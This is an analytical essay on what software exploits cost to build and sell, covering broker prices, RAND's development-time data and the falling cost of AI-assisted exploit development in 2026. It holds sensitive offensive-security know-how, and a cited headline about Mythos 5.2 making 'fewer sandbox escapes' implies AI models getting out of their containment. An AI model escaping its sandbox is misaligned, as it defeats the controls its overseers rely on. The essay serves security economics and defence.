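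The timing fits this explanation. In 2020 Apple began processing incoming iMessages in a sandbox called BlastDoor, and in 2022 it added Lockdown Mode, which switches off features that attackers often exploit. Crowdfense's next known list had much higher iPhone prices. But many other things could have changed between 2019 and 2024, so the order of events is weak evidence.

The longer development times are stronger evidence of difficulty, because richer buyers wouldn't by themselves make a phone take longer to hack. But they might ask for a better product. DeSombre Bernsen notes that American agencies may require extra tests of how often an exploit fails, which add time and cost, so some of the 18 months may be spent on testing. Her sources also benefit if their customers believe that exploits are hard to make.

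Hardening can't explain why different buyers offer different prices for the same phone, since the phone is equally hard to hack whoever is buying. CXOToday put Russian prices at about four times Crowdfense's and attributed the gap largely to the war in Ukraine and the sanctions that followed. Operation Zero, the Russian buyer, may have had customers who would pay more, or it may have had to offer more because few researchers would sell to it. It may also never have intended to pay the maximum it offered.

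### What exploits took to make before 2016

The best independent evidence on working time is older. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, examined 207 exploits dating from 2002 to 2016. They came from an anonymous group, some of whose researchers had worked for governments. Three analysts searched the group's code and notes for the dates when it found each flaw and when the exploit first worked reliably. For the 159 exploits with both dates, the median gap was 22 days. Almost a third took a week or less, 10% took more than 90 days, and the slowest took 955 days.

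The 22 days don't include the search for the flaw, which the group hadn't recorded. Ablon and Bogart asked exploit developers elsewhere, whose estimates ranged from two weeks to three months and averaged about a month. They then calculated the labour cost of an exploit from a salary of $150,000:

(1.4 × $150,000 / 261) × (21.45 + 15.73) ≈ $29,900

The 1.4 adds the employer's overheads, and 261 is the number of working days in a year. The second bracket converts 30 days of searching and 22 days of development into working days. Most exploits on the government market sold for $50,000 to $100,000 at the time, so Ablon and Bogart concluded that the price came mainly from the exploit's value and the lack of supply, not from labour.

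That conclusion is less certain than it looks, because the $29,900 leaves out failed attempts. Another team said that each of its researchers delivered about four working exploits a year. At $210,000 a year per researcher, including overheads, each exploit costs $52,500, including the time spent on failed attempts. Labour would then account for more than half the price of a $100,000 exploit and exceed the price of a $50,000 one.

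Ablon and Bogart also found that the time the group needed to develop an exploit didn't change as software makers added protections. Many exploits corrupt one of two areas of a program's memory, the stack or the heap. The stack was easier to attack, so makers protected it first, and exploit developers moved to the heap. By 2010 the heap had more protection too.

This might mean that hardening only sent attackers elsewhere, or that it made usable flaws harder to find. The group developed exploits only for flaws that it judged worth the effort. If the new protections made most flaws useless, its researchers would have spent longer searching for a good one, which nobody timed, and then exploited it as quickly as before.

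Ablon and Bogart estimated from 127 exploits that an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before an outsider discovered the flaw and made it public, although a quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half. Crowdfense estimated three to six months for exploits against important classes of phone. The two figures measure different things, because an update can break an exploit without anyone discovering the flaw. The RAND sample also included few phone exploits, with three listed for Android and none for the iPhone.

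All the data came from one group, which had removed another 20 to 30 exploits because they were too sensitive to share. If those were its best work, the sample makes exploits look easier to develop than they were. The study is good evidence that, before 2016, a skilled team could often exploit ordinary software within weeks, but poor evidence about the cost of a phone exploit chain today.

Difficulty could account for most of the current price of an iPhone exploit chain or only a quarter of it, depending on a failure rate that no firm has published. As a rough calculation, five people working on a chain for 18 months at $210,000 a year each would cost about $1.6 million, well below the $5 million to $7 million that Crowdfense offers. But if only one such project in three succeeds, the labour for each working chain costs $4.7 million.

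### Is Firefox five times easier than Chrome?

Crowdfense's list makes it possible to compare targets at a single moment, with the same buyer. Trend Micro's *Edge Under Siege* reproduces more of the list than most press reports did:

| Target | Crowdfense's price |
|---|---|
| Chrome on a desktop computer, full chain | $1.5 million |
| Windows, zero-click full chain | $1 million |
| Word or Excel, remote code execution | $500,000 |
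| Apache, Microsoft IIS or WordPress, remote code execution | $500,000 |
| Firefox, full chain | $300,000 |
| Microsoft Exchange or SharePoint, remote code execution | $250,000 |
| Windows or Linux, local privilege escalation | $100,000 |
| Cisco, Fortinet, Citrix or SonicWall, remote code execution | $100,000 |
| D-Link, TP-Link or Netgear, remote code execution | $50,000 |

The Chrome and Firefox prices make the cleanest comparison, since both are for a full chain against a browser. The Chrome price is five times the Firefox price. Firefox may be easier to exploit, but it also has far fewer users, so a Firefox chain works against fewer of the people a government might want to watch.

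If researchers could switch freely between Chrome and Firefox, the prices would be good evidence of difficulty. Nobody would accept $300,000 for a Firefox chain if the same effort would produce a Chrome chain worth $1.5 million, so any Firefox chains that Crowdfense bought would have to take much less effort to make. But an expert in Firefox may need a year to learn Chrome's code, and DeSombre Bernsen found that such specialisation is now common. There is also no public evidence that anyone has sold Crowdfense a Firefox chain. It may be that nobody accepts the $300,000 offer and that Crowdfense doesn't much mind.

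Prices for Tor Browser exploits suggest that demand matters a great deal. The browser, which hides its users' locations, is a modified version of Firefox, so many flaws affect both. Someone familiar with the trade told Ablon and Bogart that governments paid about 100 times as much for Tor Browser exploits as defenders paid for Firefox flaws. Ablon and Bogart also cite a rule of thumb that government and criminal buyers pay ten times as much as defenders, largely because they are buying finished exploits rather than reports of flaws. That leaves another factor of ten, which may reflect how badly governments want to identify people who use Tor. This is a very rough estimate from one anonymous source, but even half that factor would be as large as the gap between Chrome and Firefox.

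A fivefold price difference is therefore not evidence that Chrome is five times harder to exploit. The number of working exploit chains the same team could produce for each browser in a year would be a better measure of difficulty.

Crowdfense's prices are also too coarse to rank similar products. It offers $100,000 for exploits against network equipment from any of seven makers, and the same for taking control of Windows or Linux from a limited account. These are unlikely to be equally hard. Crowdfense has probably sorted its targets into a few price bands, so a maker could improve its product's security considerably without moving into a higher band.

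### Why firewall exploits are cheap

Firewalls and similar equipment sit at the edge of an organisation's network, so an attacker who controls one can often reach the computers behind it. Trend Micro gives the example of Ivanti Connect Secure, which lets employees connect to their employer's network remotely and has about 33,000 installations, mostly in companies and governments. Spies have used a single edge-device exploit against hundreds of victims. At Crowdfense's price of $100,000 for a Cisco or Fortinet exploit, attacking 200 organisations would cost $500 each.

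Trend Micro considers these exploits "significantly underpriced" for the access they provide, but a low price for something valuable is normal when many people can supply it, because competition can keep the price near the production cost. Suppose a Fortinet exploit is worth $5 million to a spy agency, and ten teams could each make one for $40,000. A team that asked for $5 million would lose the sale to one that asked for $100,000. If only one team could make the exploit, it could charge close to $5 million, the most the agency would pay.

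There is some reason to expect flaws in firewalls to be plentiful. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, a summary of research with economists and policy researchers at MIT and Harvard, argues that how plentiful flaws are depends on how mature the software is. Outsiders have spent many years searching Chrome and the iPhone for flaws. If they have searched firewalls less thoroughly, more of the easily found flaws will remain.

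Weak demand could also produce a low price. Crowdfense's customers may mostly want to follow individuals, and a phone is more useful for that than a firewall. Other attackers may not need a zero-day. Trend Micro describes a group that began exploiting an Ivanti flaw in March 2025, about a month after the patch came out, because many customers hadn't installed it.

The number of attacks helps distinguish between these explanations. Ivanti's product suffered four major campaigns within 18 months, and Trend Micro describes edge devices as the preferred target of state-sponsored spies. Frequent use at a low price suggests that exploits are easy to supply. Low demand is a less plausible explanation for the price of firewall exploits than for the price of Chrome exploits, so the firewall price is probably a better guide to difficulty. However, some of those attacks used n-days, and Crowdfense publishes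 no price for Ivanti exploits, so the attack and price evidence doesn't all concern the same product.

### The price of secrecy

The Pwn2Own hacking contest pays researchers to break into fully patched devices, which involves much of the work that a broker would pay for. But the contest's organiser, the Zero Day Initiative, then passes the flaws to the devices' makers, so the exploit soon stops working on updated devices.

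Trend Micro, which runs the initiative, compared Pwn2Own prizes with Crowdfense's prices. Phone exploit chains won $150,000 to $250,000 at the contest, while Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million. Trend Micro puts that premium at 20 to 40 times, but at only two to five times for home and small-office devices such as routers. The second range is too narrow, because prizes for individual routers started at $3,000 and Crowdfense's $50,000 is almost 17 times that.

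Crowdfense's prices exceed the prizes by a much larger factor for phones than for routers. If difficulty alone determined what buyers paid, the factor should be about the same for both. The difference suggests that secrecy is worth more for phone exploits. Most phones install patches soon after they appear, so breaking into an up-to-date phone takes a zero-day, while an n-day will still work on many home routers because they go unpatched for years.

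The two sales differ in more than secrecy. Crowdfense's top phone prices are for zero-click chains, which the contest doesn't necessarily require, and a broker's customer may also expect months of maintenance. Contestants get publicity that a broker's suppliers don't. Prizes are also low for reasons unrelated to the exploit. HackerOne argues that defenders can't safely match the prices attackers pay, because very large public rewards would tempt programmers to quit their jobs and hunt for bugs, leaving too few people to fix them.

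Trend Micro treats the small premium for home devices as further evidence that edge exploits are underpriced. But Pwn2Own didn't include Cisco or Fortinet firewalls, so there is no prize for them to compare with Crowdfense's $100,000 price. And a small premium may only mean that keeping a router flaw secret isn't worth much.

### Cheaper ways in, and the cost of selling to governments

Governments often don't need a zero-day. DeSombre Bernsen compares zero-days to F-35 fighter jets and n-days to cheap drones, since the jet can do things the drone can't but either can deliver a payload. An agency that can trick someone into revealing a password has little reason to spend $1 million on an exploit. If companies got better at stopping such tricks, demand for exploits would rise and push up their price, even if exploits were no harder to make.

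The way the United States buys exploits also raises prices. Small firms struggle to get the security clearances and pass the audits that government contracts require, so they sell through larger contractors or middlemen. A former White House cyber official told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher who didn't know the going rate might sell a bug for $100,000, and the final customer might pay $750,000 to $1 million. If each broker added 15%, the top of the range that Roberts and colleagues heard, the bug would have to pass through about 15 brokers to reach $750,000. So most of the mark-up in this example must come from something else, such as testing, the contractor's overheads or the researcher's ignorance of the market.

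Some agencies won't tell suppliers which products they want to hack, in case their targets leak. Suppliers then spend months on exploits that nobody buys and have to recover the cost from the ones that sell. A small firm may make only one or two sales a year, so the price of each has to cover the months in between.

A large buyer can also push prices down. Ablon and Bogart thought a government could control prices more if it coordinated its purchases. American agencies rarely do. According to DeSombre Bernsen, moving money between agencies for a joint purchase takes too long, and some agencies refuse to let a supplier sell the same exploit to another part of the government. Two agencies may therefore each pay for an exploit when one purchase would have served both.

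Legal risk can raise prices as well. WhatsApp's victory over NSO worried American suppliers because no court has tested whether the national security exception in US anti-hacking law would protect them. A firm that expects to be sued has to charge more or leave the market, so prices may rise even though the researchers' work hasn't changed.

### A market divided by Chinese law

China has a large share of the world's skilled hackers. Its researchers reported 27% of the vulnerabilities submitted to the bug bounties of Apple, Android and Microsoft between 2017 and 2023, according to DeSombre Bernsen. In 2018 the government effectively banned them from travelling to foreign hacking contests, and Chinese participation in Pwn2Own fell to zero.

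Since 2021, China has required technology companies operating there, including foreign ones, to report vulnerabilities to the government within 48 hours. The government encourages them to include code that demonstrates the flaw. Late that year, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba found a critical flaw in Log4j, a widely used software library, and told its American maintainers instead of the Chinese authorities. Regulators suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba for six months.

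Chinese agencies can therefore get some information for free that a Western agency would have to buy. They also deliberately keep down the prices they pay, DeSombre Bernsen reports, and they get more use out of each exploit they buy by sharing it among several hacking groups. Western buyers have probably lost access to many Chinese sellers, which would tend to raise the prices Western buyers pay.

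The Chinese and Western exploit markets are separate enough that comparing prices between them is misleading. If a Chinese agency paid $500,000 for an iPhone chain that would cost a Western one $5 million, the tenfold difference would come from the two markets' laws and buyers, since the phone is the same. The separation isn't complete, because Chinese researchers still report flaws to American companies and China seems to buy some exploits abroad. The United States blacklisted COSEINC, the Singaporean firm that once quoted Hacking Team $360,000 for a sandbox escape, probably because it sold exploits to the Chinese government.

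## How much has AI lowered the cost of making an exploit?

Broker prices reflect both difficulty and demand, but researchers can measure what it costs to make an exploit with AI because AI companies charge for the text their models read and write. In 2026, AI companies and security firms published costs for many searches for flaws, ranging from about $4 to about $40,000.

Much of that range exists because the money bought different things. A candidate is a suspected bug that nobody has checked, and a confirmed flaw is a bug that the software's maker accepts as a security problem. A crash shows that an attacker can trigger the flaw, but it isn't yet a working exploit, let alone a full chain.

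### Hundreds of flaws in Firefox

Early in 2026, Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox's code for vulnerabilities. In two weeks, the model scanned nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic sent 112 reports to Mozilla, Firefox's maker. Mozilla accepted 22 vulnerabilities and rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025.

Anthropic then had the model try to exploit the flaws. Several hundred attempts cost about $4,000 and produced two working exploits, or about $2,000 per exploit. Both worked only in a test environment without the browser's sandbox, so neither could have taken over a real user's computer.

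Anthropic announced its next major model for this work, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 and released it only to selected partners. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Mozilla, 2026) credits the model with finding 271 of the bugs fixed in a single release, 180 of them high severity. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

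These are counts of bugs, and an attacker could build far fewer exploits from them. Mozilla rates a bug's severity mainly by how the program crashes and assumes that someone could exploit it with enough effort, usually without building an exploit to check. Some of the bugs were sandbox escapes, which are useful only as part of a chain. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, but most of that work was defensive, and an attacker who finds a flaw doesn't have to fix it.

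### What a working exploit costs

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated Anthropic's Firefox exploit experiment with Mythos Preview. The newer model succeeded 181 times, again without the browser's sandbox, whereas Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice. If the new attempts also cost $4,000 in total, each success cost about $22. If they cost ten times as much, each cost about $220. But the model could succeed with the same flaw many times, so the 181 successes are not 181 different exploits.

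The same team published costs for two exploits that turn a limited Linux account into full control of the machine. One cost under $1,000 and took half a day, and the other cost under $2,000 and took less than a day. Both used n-days and needed a permission that most hardened machines don't grant. The team gave the model 100 known flaws, and the model picked 40 to attack and succeeded with more than half of them. The team then wrote up the two exploits it thought best showed what the model could do. The average cost per success may have been quite different, since it would include the failed attempts.

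Anthropic's most useful cost data come from *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Mythos Preview the patches for 21 recent Windows flaws, but not the source code. The model used 18 of the flaws to crash Windows, for a total of about $2,200, or $122 per flaw. It also wrote eight exploits that took full control of the machine, for a total of $15,700, or about $1,960 each. A working exploit cost 16 times as much as a crash, so the cost of a crash greatly understates the cost of hacking.

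In Ablon and Bogart's data from before 2016, exploiting a flaw already found took a median of 22 days, or about $12,700 of labour at the pay they assumed. Against that rough baseline, the $1,960 cost with AI is about six times lower. The true factor could be larger, because Windows has gained defences since then and a human would probably need longer now. It could also be smaller, because the $1,960 leaves out the researchers' own time and a patch shows where the flaw is.

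AI has lowered the cost of some attacks much more than others. Mythos Preview found flaws in the core of Linux that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it hadn't exploited any of them remotely. Human researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times with one type of trick, so Mozilla changed the browser's design to prevent it. Mozilla saw in its logs that the AI models tried the trick repeatedly and failed.

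Carlini and colleagues expect AI to weaken defences that only make an attack tedious, because a model can work through tedious steps quickly. They expect defences that block a step completely to remain important. Two products that took human experts equally long to break could therefore cost very different amounts to break with AI.

### The newest models and government tests

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on two sets of tests that outside researchers had built from patched flaws (*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, 2026). ExploitBench contains 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. Mythos Preview wrote exploits that ran their own code in the engine for 21 of them. ExploitGym contains 898 flaws in a wider range of software. With a limit of two hours per task and some defences switched off, Mythos Preview solved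 157, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

That was in May. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to The Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026). Higher success rates make exploits cheaper because less money goes to failed attempts. But ExploitBench gives the model the patch for each flaw, so even a perfect score is weak evidence of what it costs to find a new flaw.

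Astra also found two zero-days during testing, and OpenAI rated its cyber capabilities "Critical". *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026) explains that this level is for models that can independently find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended systems. OpenAI limited the model to reviewing and patching code.

Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 did at least as well as Mythos 5 across its cyber tests, and much better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all of them. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November and said it was better at finding vulnerabilities.

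AI companies have a commercial interest in showing that their models are capable, so outside tests are a useful check. The UK government's AI Security Institute found in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was a step up from earlier ones, most clearly in simulated attacks with many steps. Epoch AI, a research group, gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in exploit development.

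The institute later found that Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a simulated company network, as Epoch AI reported. It estimated that human experts would need several working days for the same attack. At $100 an hour, four days of one expert's time costs $3,200, so AI can't save more than a few thousand dollars per expert on each such attack. An attacker can also run many attacks at once without hiring anyone, which may be the bigger change.

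### Why computing is only part of the cost

Most of these figures cover only what the AI company charged. Alfredo Pesoli, Herman Errico and Lorenzo Cavallaro, in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, proposed a model that adds the human work. The cost of each exploitable flaw is:

C = (G + V + I) / (N × s × e)

Here *G* is the cost of generating *N* candidates with AI, *V* is the cost of checking them, and *I* is the cost of working out which genuine flaws an attacker could exploit. *s* is the share of candidates that are genuine, and *e* is the share of genuine flaws that are exploitable.

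Suppose a team spends $20,000 on computing and gets 1,000 candidates. An expert paid $100 an hour spends an hour checking each one, which costs $100,000. Only 10% are genuine, so 100 flaws remain. The expert spends ten hours assessing each of those, which costs another $100,000, and finds that 20% are exploitable. The team has spent $220,000 on 20 exploitable flaws, or $11,000 each:

($20,000 + $100,000 + $100,000) / (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.2) = $11,000

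Computing accounts for only 9% of the total cost, so each exploitable flaw would still cost $10,000 even if computing were free. A better model could help more by producing fewer false alarms. If half the candidates were real flaws instead of a tenth, the cost per exploitable flaw would fall to $6,200, even though the expert would have five times as many flaws to assess.

The largest savings come from automating the expert's work. If the expert needed only a tenth of the time for both tasks, each exploitable flaw would cost $2,000, half of it for computing. Computing would probably cost more than that, because the model would be doing work that the expert used to do. This is roughly what happened in Anthropic's Windows test, where a program ran each exploit on a fresh machine and checked whether it had gained full control, so no expert had to judge whether the flaw was exploitable.

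Pesoli and colleagues also applied their model to the 112 Firefox reports. Nobody had published the real hours or wages, so they assumed for illustration that checking took half an hour to two hours per report, at $100 to $250 an hour. Checking would then have cost between $5,600 and $56,000 in total, or $255 to $2,545 for each of the 22 accepted vulnerabilities. According to Carlini and colleagues, all 112 reports described real bugs, but most of the bugs didn't count as vulnerabilities. A tool that only confirms crashes would not have separated the vulnerabilities from the other bugs.

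Pesoli and colleagues distinguish production cost from price. In their model, a price depends on how useful the product is to the buyer, how scarce it is, whether the sale is exclusive, what legal risks it carries, and whether the buyer has a cheaper alternative. Production cost limits the supply but doesn't set the price by itself. A flaw that cost $11,000 to find and assess might sell for far more, or for nothing if the software's maker patches it the next day. They therefore did not try to estimate broker prices from the cost of using AI.

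### Flaws for $4 and $25

The lowest figures come from firms that sell security products. Xint, which sells AI tools for finding bugs, reports in *The falling cost of a hack* that it tested publicly available models on one critical flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The best model from eight months earlier had run for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding it. In July 2026 a model found the flaw for $43, and in September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

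The computing cost of finding a flaw thus fell tenfold in about two months, but none of the models had to exploit the flaw. In the worked example above, making computing ten times cheaper would lower the cost of an exploitable flaw from $11,000 to $10,100.

Xint also knew that the flaw was there. Someone looking for unknown flaws has to pay for the searches that find nothing. When Anthropic searched OpenBSD with Mythos Preview, the run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The full search of 1,000 runs cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Pesoli and colleagues took "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48, which puts the average at no more than $417 to $833 per finding.

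The other very low figure comes from Anyday Security's *“No Public PoC” Is Dead* (2026). The firm gave an AI model called GLM-5.3 the public advisories and patches for hundreds of flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Windows and Linux. The model produced at least a crash for more than 200 of them, at a median cost of $25.42. Anyday Security offers the results to defenders through its service, so it benefits if they believe attackers can get exploits cheaply.

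It isn't clear whether the median covers every success or only the working exploits. If $25.42 is the cost of a crash, and exploits cost 16 times as much as crashes, as they did in Anthropic's Windows test, an exploit would cost about $400. But the one exploit that the firm priced individually, which gave a limited Linux account control of the system, cost $48.65.

Anyday Security's result also matters because GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Schechter defined cost to break as the lowest expected cost for anyone, and many attackers can't use Mythos Preview or get Astra to write exploits. Nobody can withdraw or restrict an open-weight model, so it lowers the cost for all of these attackers, even if it is less capable.

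### Full chains against Chrome

Three security firms have described using AI to build more complete attacks on Chrome or Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based. In April 2026, Mohan Pedhapati of the firm Hacktron used Claude Opus to build an exploit chain against an outdated copy of Chromium inside the chat program Discord. The work took about a week and cost $2,283 in AI charges, according to VPN Central's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain*. Pedhapati also spent about 20 hours guiding the model. At $100 an hour, his time would bring the total to about $4,300.

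Three months later, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra needed much less guidance. Pedhapati's *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* describes it writing an exploit for a recent version of Chrome with only limited nudges. The exploit took over the part of the browser that displays web pages, but an attacker would still have needed a way out of the sandbox.

XBOW's exploit chain from August escaped completely. The Hacker News reported that the six days of work cost about $40,000 in AI charges. One researcher, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, built the chain by directing AI agents, models that carry out a series of steps by themselves. The agents searched the code, tested ideas and wrote the first drafts of the exploit, while XBOW's researchers chose the targets, questioned the results and decided which pieces to combine. Dolan-Gavitt estimated that a team of four would have needed six to nine months without AI.

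This is one of the few cases with a baseline for the same product. At the $210,000 a year that Ablon and Bogart assumed for each researcher, four people working for six to nine months would cost $420,000 to $630,000. Adding about $5,000 for six days of Dolan-Gavitt's work brings the AI-assisted cost to $45,000. By that estimate, AI cut the cost of the chain by a factor of nine to 14.

But the six days followed months of preparation. XBOW took on the challenge in January, and its first full chain took two months. If the preparation took two people six months and cost $210,000, spreading that over two chains would bring the total cost of each to $150,000, only about three to four times cheaper than the baseline. The baseline is also one person's estimate, and XBOW sells AI-driven security testing, so it benefits from a dramatic comparison.

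Another chain took much longer. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* reports that its researchers needed three months of part-time work to combine five Chrome flaws into a reliable exploit, although AI did a large share of the work. They finished in early June and earned $117,000 in rewards. XBOW may have been faster because it used a newer model and had already built one chain.

| Test | What it produced | AI charges |
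|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 on Firefox | Two exploits, with the sandbox removed | $4,000 |
| Mythos Preview on OpenBSD | Several dozen findings | under $20,000 |
| Mythos Preview on Windows patches | Crashes from 18 flaws | $2,200 |
| Mythos Preview on Windows patches | Eight working exploits | $15,700 |
| Xint's test, September | One flaw that Xint already knew, found again | $4.24 |
| Anyday Security's test | At least a crash | $25.42 per flaw (median) |
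| Hacktron on outdated Chromium | Exploit chain | $2,283, plus about 20 hours of guidance |
| XBOW on current Chrome | Full chain | $40,000, plus six days of a researcher's time |

### Reliability, stealth and upkeep

A government that buys an exploit usually wants it to work the first time, go unnoticed and keep working for months. Tests of AI models rarely measure all three.

Of the requirements, reliability has the most encouraging results for attackers. For one of the ExploitBench flaws, the published exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. It used a plan that one of the benchmark's creators had once discussed with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and which they had dismissed as too complex. This is only one case, but it shows that a model can sometimes write a more reliable exploit than people have.

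Proving that an exploit is reliable is a separate expense. To be 95% sure that it fails less than once in 100 attempts, a tester needs about 300 successes in a row. A program can run those trials cheaply on virtual computers. Phone exploits cost more to test because they may behave differently on each phone model.

There is much less evidence about stealth. Anthropic's Windows test counted an exploit as a success if it gained full control of the machine, and didn't score how easily a defender would notice it. Xiao and colleagues acknowledged that a real attacker would also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, all of which take time and resources. Someone who buys an exploit to watch a single person for months may care more about avoiding detection than about its cost.

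AI could make it cheaper or more expensive to keep an exploit chain working. XBOW nearly lost one version of its chain because Google already knew about one of the flaws. The team had built the chain from interchangeable parts and had spares ready, so it got the chain working again by replacing that part. If AI can produce spares quickly, a patch sets attackers back less. But software makers also use AI to find and fix flaws, so exploits may stop working sooner. If a replacement chain costs $40,000 and each one lasts three months, a year of access costs $160,000. If each lasts only one month, a year costs $480,000, unless the attacker can save money by replacing only the broken part.

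None of the costs above is for a zero-click chain against a current phone, the product for which brokers advertise their highest prices. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview found flaws that let them take control of smartphones, but they didn't say what those results cost or whether any of the attacks worked remotely.

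## How have exploit prices responded to AI?

If AI makes exploits cheaper to produce, competition among sellers should lower prices. Software makers and rival hackers can also use AI to search the same code, so an exploit may stop working sooner, and buyers will pay less for it. But if makers fix many more flaws, attackers have fewer left to find, which makes the remaining exploits scarcer and more expensive.

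| Effect of AI | Price of an exploit | Number sold | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper production | Falls | Rises | Less labour and computing per exploit |
| Shorter life | Falls | Falls, unless buyers need replacements | Owners lose their exploits sooner |
| Fewer flaws left | Rises | Falls | The same team with the same tools takes longer |

These effects can cancel out. In the earlier supply and demand example, an exploit chain cost $2 million. If AI made chains twice as easy to produce, the price would fall to $1.2 million. If makers then fixed so many flaws that chains became twice as hard to produce, the price would return to $2 million. Someone who saw only the price might conclude that AI had changed nothing.

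### What a shorter life does to the price

Suppose an exploit gives its owner intelligence worth *u* a year for as long as it works. Let λ be the yearly rate at which owners lose such exploits, and *r* the discount rate, which lowers the value of benefits that arrive later. The chance that the exploit still works after *t* years is e^(−λt), and a dollar received then is worth e^(−rt) dollars today. Adding up the value over all future years gives:

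V = u / (r + λ)

The expected life is 1/λ, so the RAND study's average of 6.9 years gives a λ of about 0.145. With *r* at 10% and *u* at $1 million, the exploit is worth about $4.1 million. If AI cuts the expected life to one year, λ rises to 1 and the value falls by 78%, to about $910,000, even though the exploit is no easier to make.

How much value exploits lose when their lives shorten depends on how long they lasted before. Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, thinks RAND's figure almost certainly overstates how long exploits last now. If the average had already fallen to three years before the 2026 models appeared, a further fall to one year would cut an exploit's value by 61%. Crowdfense put the life of important phone exploits at three to six months, and a fall from six months to three would cut their value by 49%.

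The formula also assumes that an exploit is equally useful every month. An agency that needs to get into one suspect's phone this week cares little whether the exploit will still work next year. In *AI closes vulnerability window as zero-day exploits surge* (Geenens, 2026), an executive at the security company Radware argues that attackers will use their exploits sooner as exploits' lives get shorter. Using them sooner would recover some of the lost value.

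Buyers might even spend more in total. To replace one exploit that lasts 6.9 years, a buyer would need about seven that last one year. At $910,000 each, they would cost about $6.3 million, compared with $4.1 million for the long-lived one.

AI could also raise what a buyer will pay by making exploits cheaper to maintain. Ellis considers maintenance the largest lifetime cost of an exploit chain against a well-defended target, and gives the example of one that costs $200,000 a month to keep working. If that chain produced $5 million of intelligence a year and lasted six months on average, it would be worth about $1.2 million after maintenance. Halving the maintenance cost would raise its value to $1.8 million.

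In at least one documented case, AI made an exploit useless before attackers could use it. In 2025, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. According to Ellis, Google's threat analysts had separately concluded that somebody was preparing to exploit it.

### The half-day

In August 2026, Claudia d'Antoine of Margin Research named a type of exploit the "half-day". It is technically a zero-day, but AI models search the software it targets so heavily that a buyer has to assume the flaw won't stay secret for long. d'Antoine describes it as "halfway to n", meaning on its way to becoming an n-day.

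In her account, many of the best exploit researchers used to work in separate firms that kept their methods secret, and now train shared models at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. They train the models on the most popular software and hardware, because they know those products best and so much critical work depends on them. The models may therefore be most likely to find flaws in the products for which brokers have offered the most.

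A buyer of a half-day faces several risks. The maker may fix the flaw soon after the sale. A rival may own the same exploit, or the buyer may already have several like it. If the seller found the flaw using someone else's AI tools, the owner of those tools may know about it too. Some customers may also stop buying because they believe their own AI will soon supply everything they need.

d'Antoine doesn't think half-days are worthless. She compares them to n-days that keep their value because the maker never patches the version a customer wants to attack. She expects volatility, with the market quickly becoming oversupplied or undersupplied depending on the product, the type of exploit and the best open models at the time. The formula shows why buyers might struggle to agree on a price. Someone who expects an exploit to last two years would value it at nearly seven times as much as someone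 who expects three months.

XBOW's experience with Chrome fits this argument. The firm nearly lost one version of its exploit chain because Google already knew about a flaw the chain relied on. But d'Antoine gives no prices. Her post is an informed argument about how buyers should value exploits, which may differ from how they actually value them.

### Do record prices show that discovery is still scarce?

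AISLE, which sells AI for finding and fixing flaws, has made the opposing argument. In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Vlcek accepts that AI has made shallow bugs easy to find and known exploits easy to reproduce, but argues that flaws the public models can't find have become more valuable. An exploit is worth millions only while few people know about it. Everyone who asks the same model the same question gets similar answers, so those answers give nobody an advantage.

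His main evidence is that top prices have risen, from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019 and $7 million to $9 million "today". He reasons that if discovery were becoming a commodity, the new supply would have pushed prices down.

The dates don't support this. The $1.5 million and $2.5 million were Zerodium's offers, and the $7 million to $9 million matches the list that Crowdfense published in 2024, about two years before Mythos Preview. All of these prices predate the models that found hundreds of flaws in Firefox or helped XBOW build its Chrome chain. The series also switches from iPhones to Android and then to attacks by text message, and from one broker to another. Crowdfense's figures were offers, with no public evidence of a sale, although Vlcek writes that Chrome and Safari exploits "trade at $3 million".

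The older prices suggest that better tools don't necessarily make the best exploits cheaper, because brokers raised their offers while fuzzers and other automated tools were improving. Makers were also hardening their products in those years, which may have outweighed the help that attackers got from the tools. Hardening might also outweigh the help they get from AI, but a price from 2024 can't show that it has.

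Vlcek also treats a broker's price as a conservative estimate of the harm an exploit could do, because a rational buyer expects to gain more than they pay. He thinks the most valuable flaw for a typical company is one that lets a stranger take over its remote-access equipment, file-transfer program or e-mail gateway. Yet Crowdfense offers only $100,000 for exploits against firewalls and similar equipment, perhaps because many people can supply them. The price is therefore a poor guide to the harm these exploits could do.

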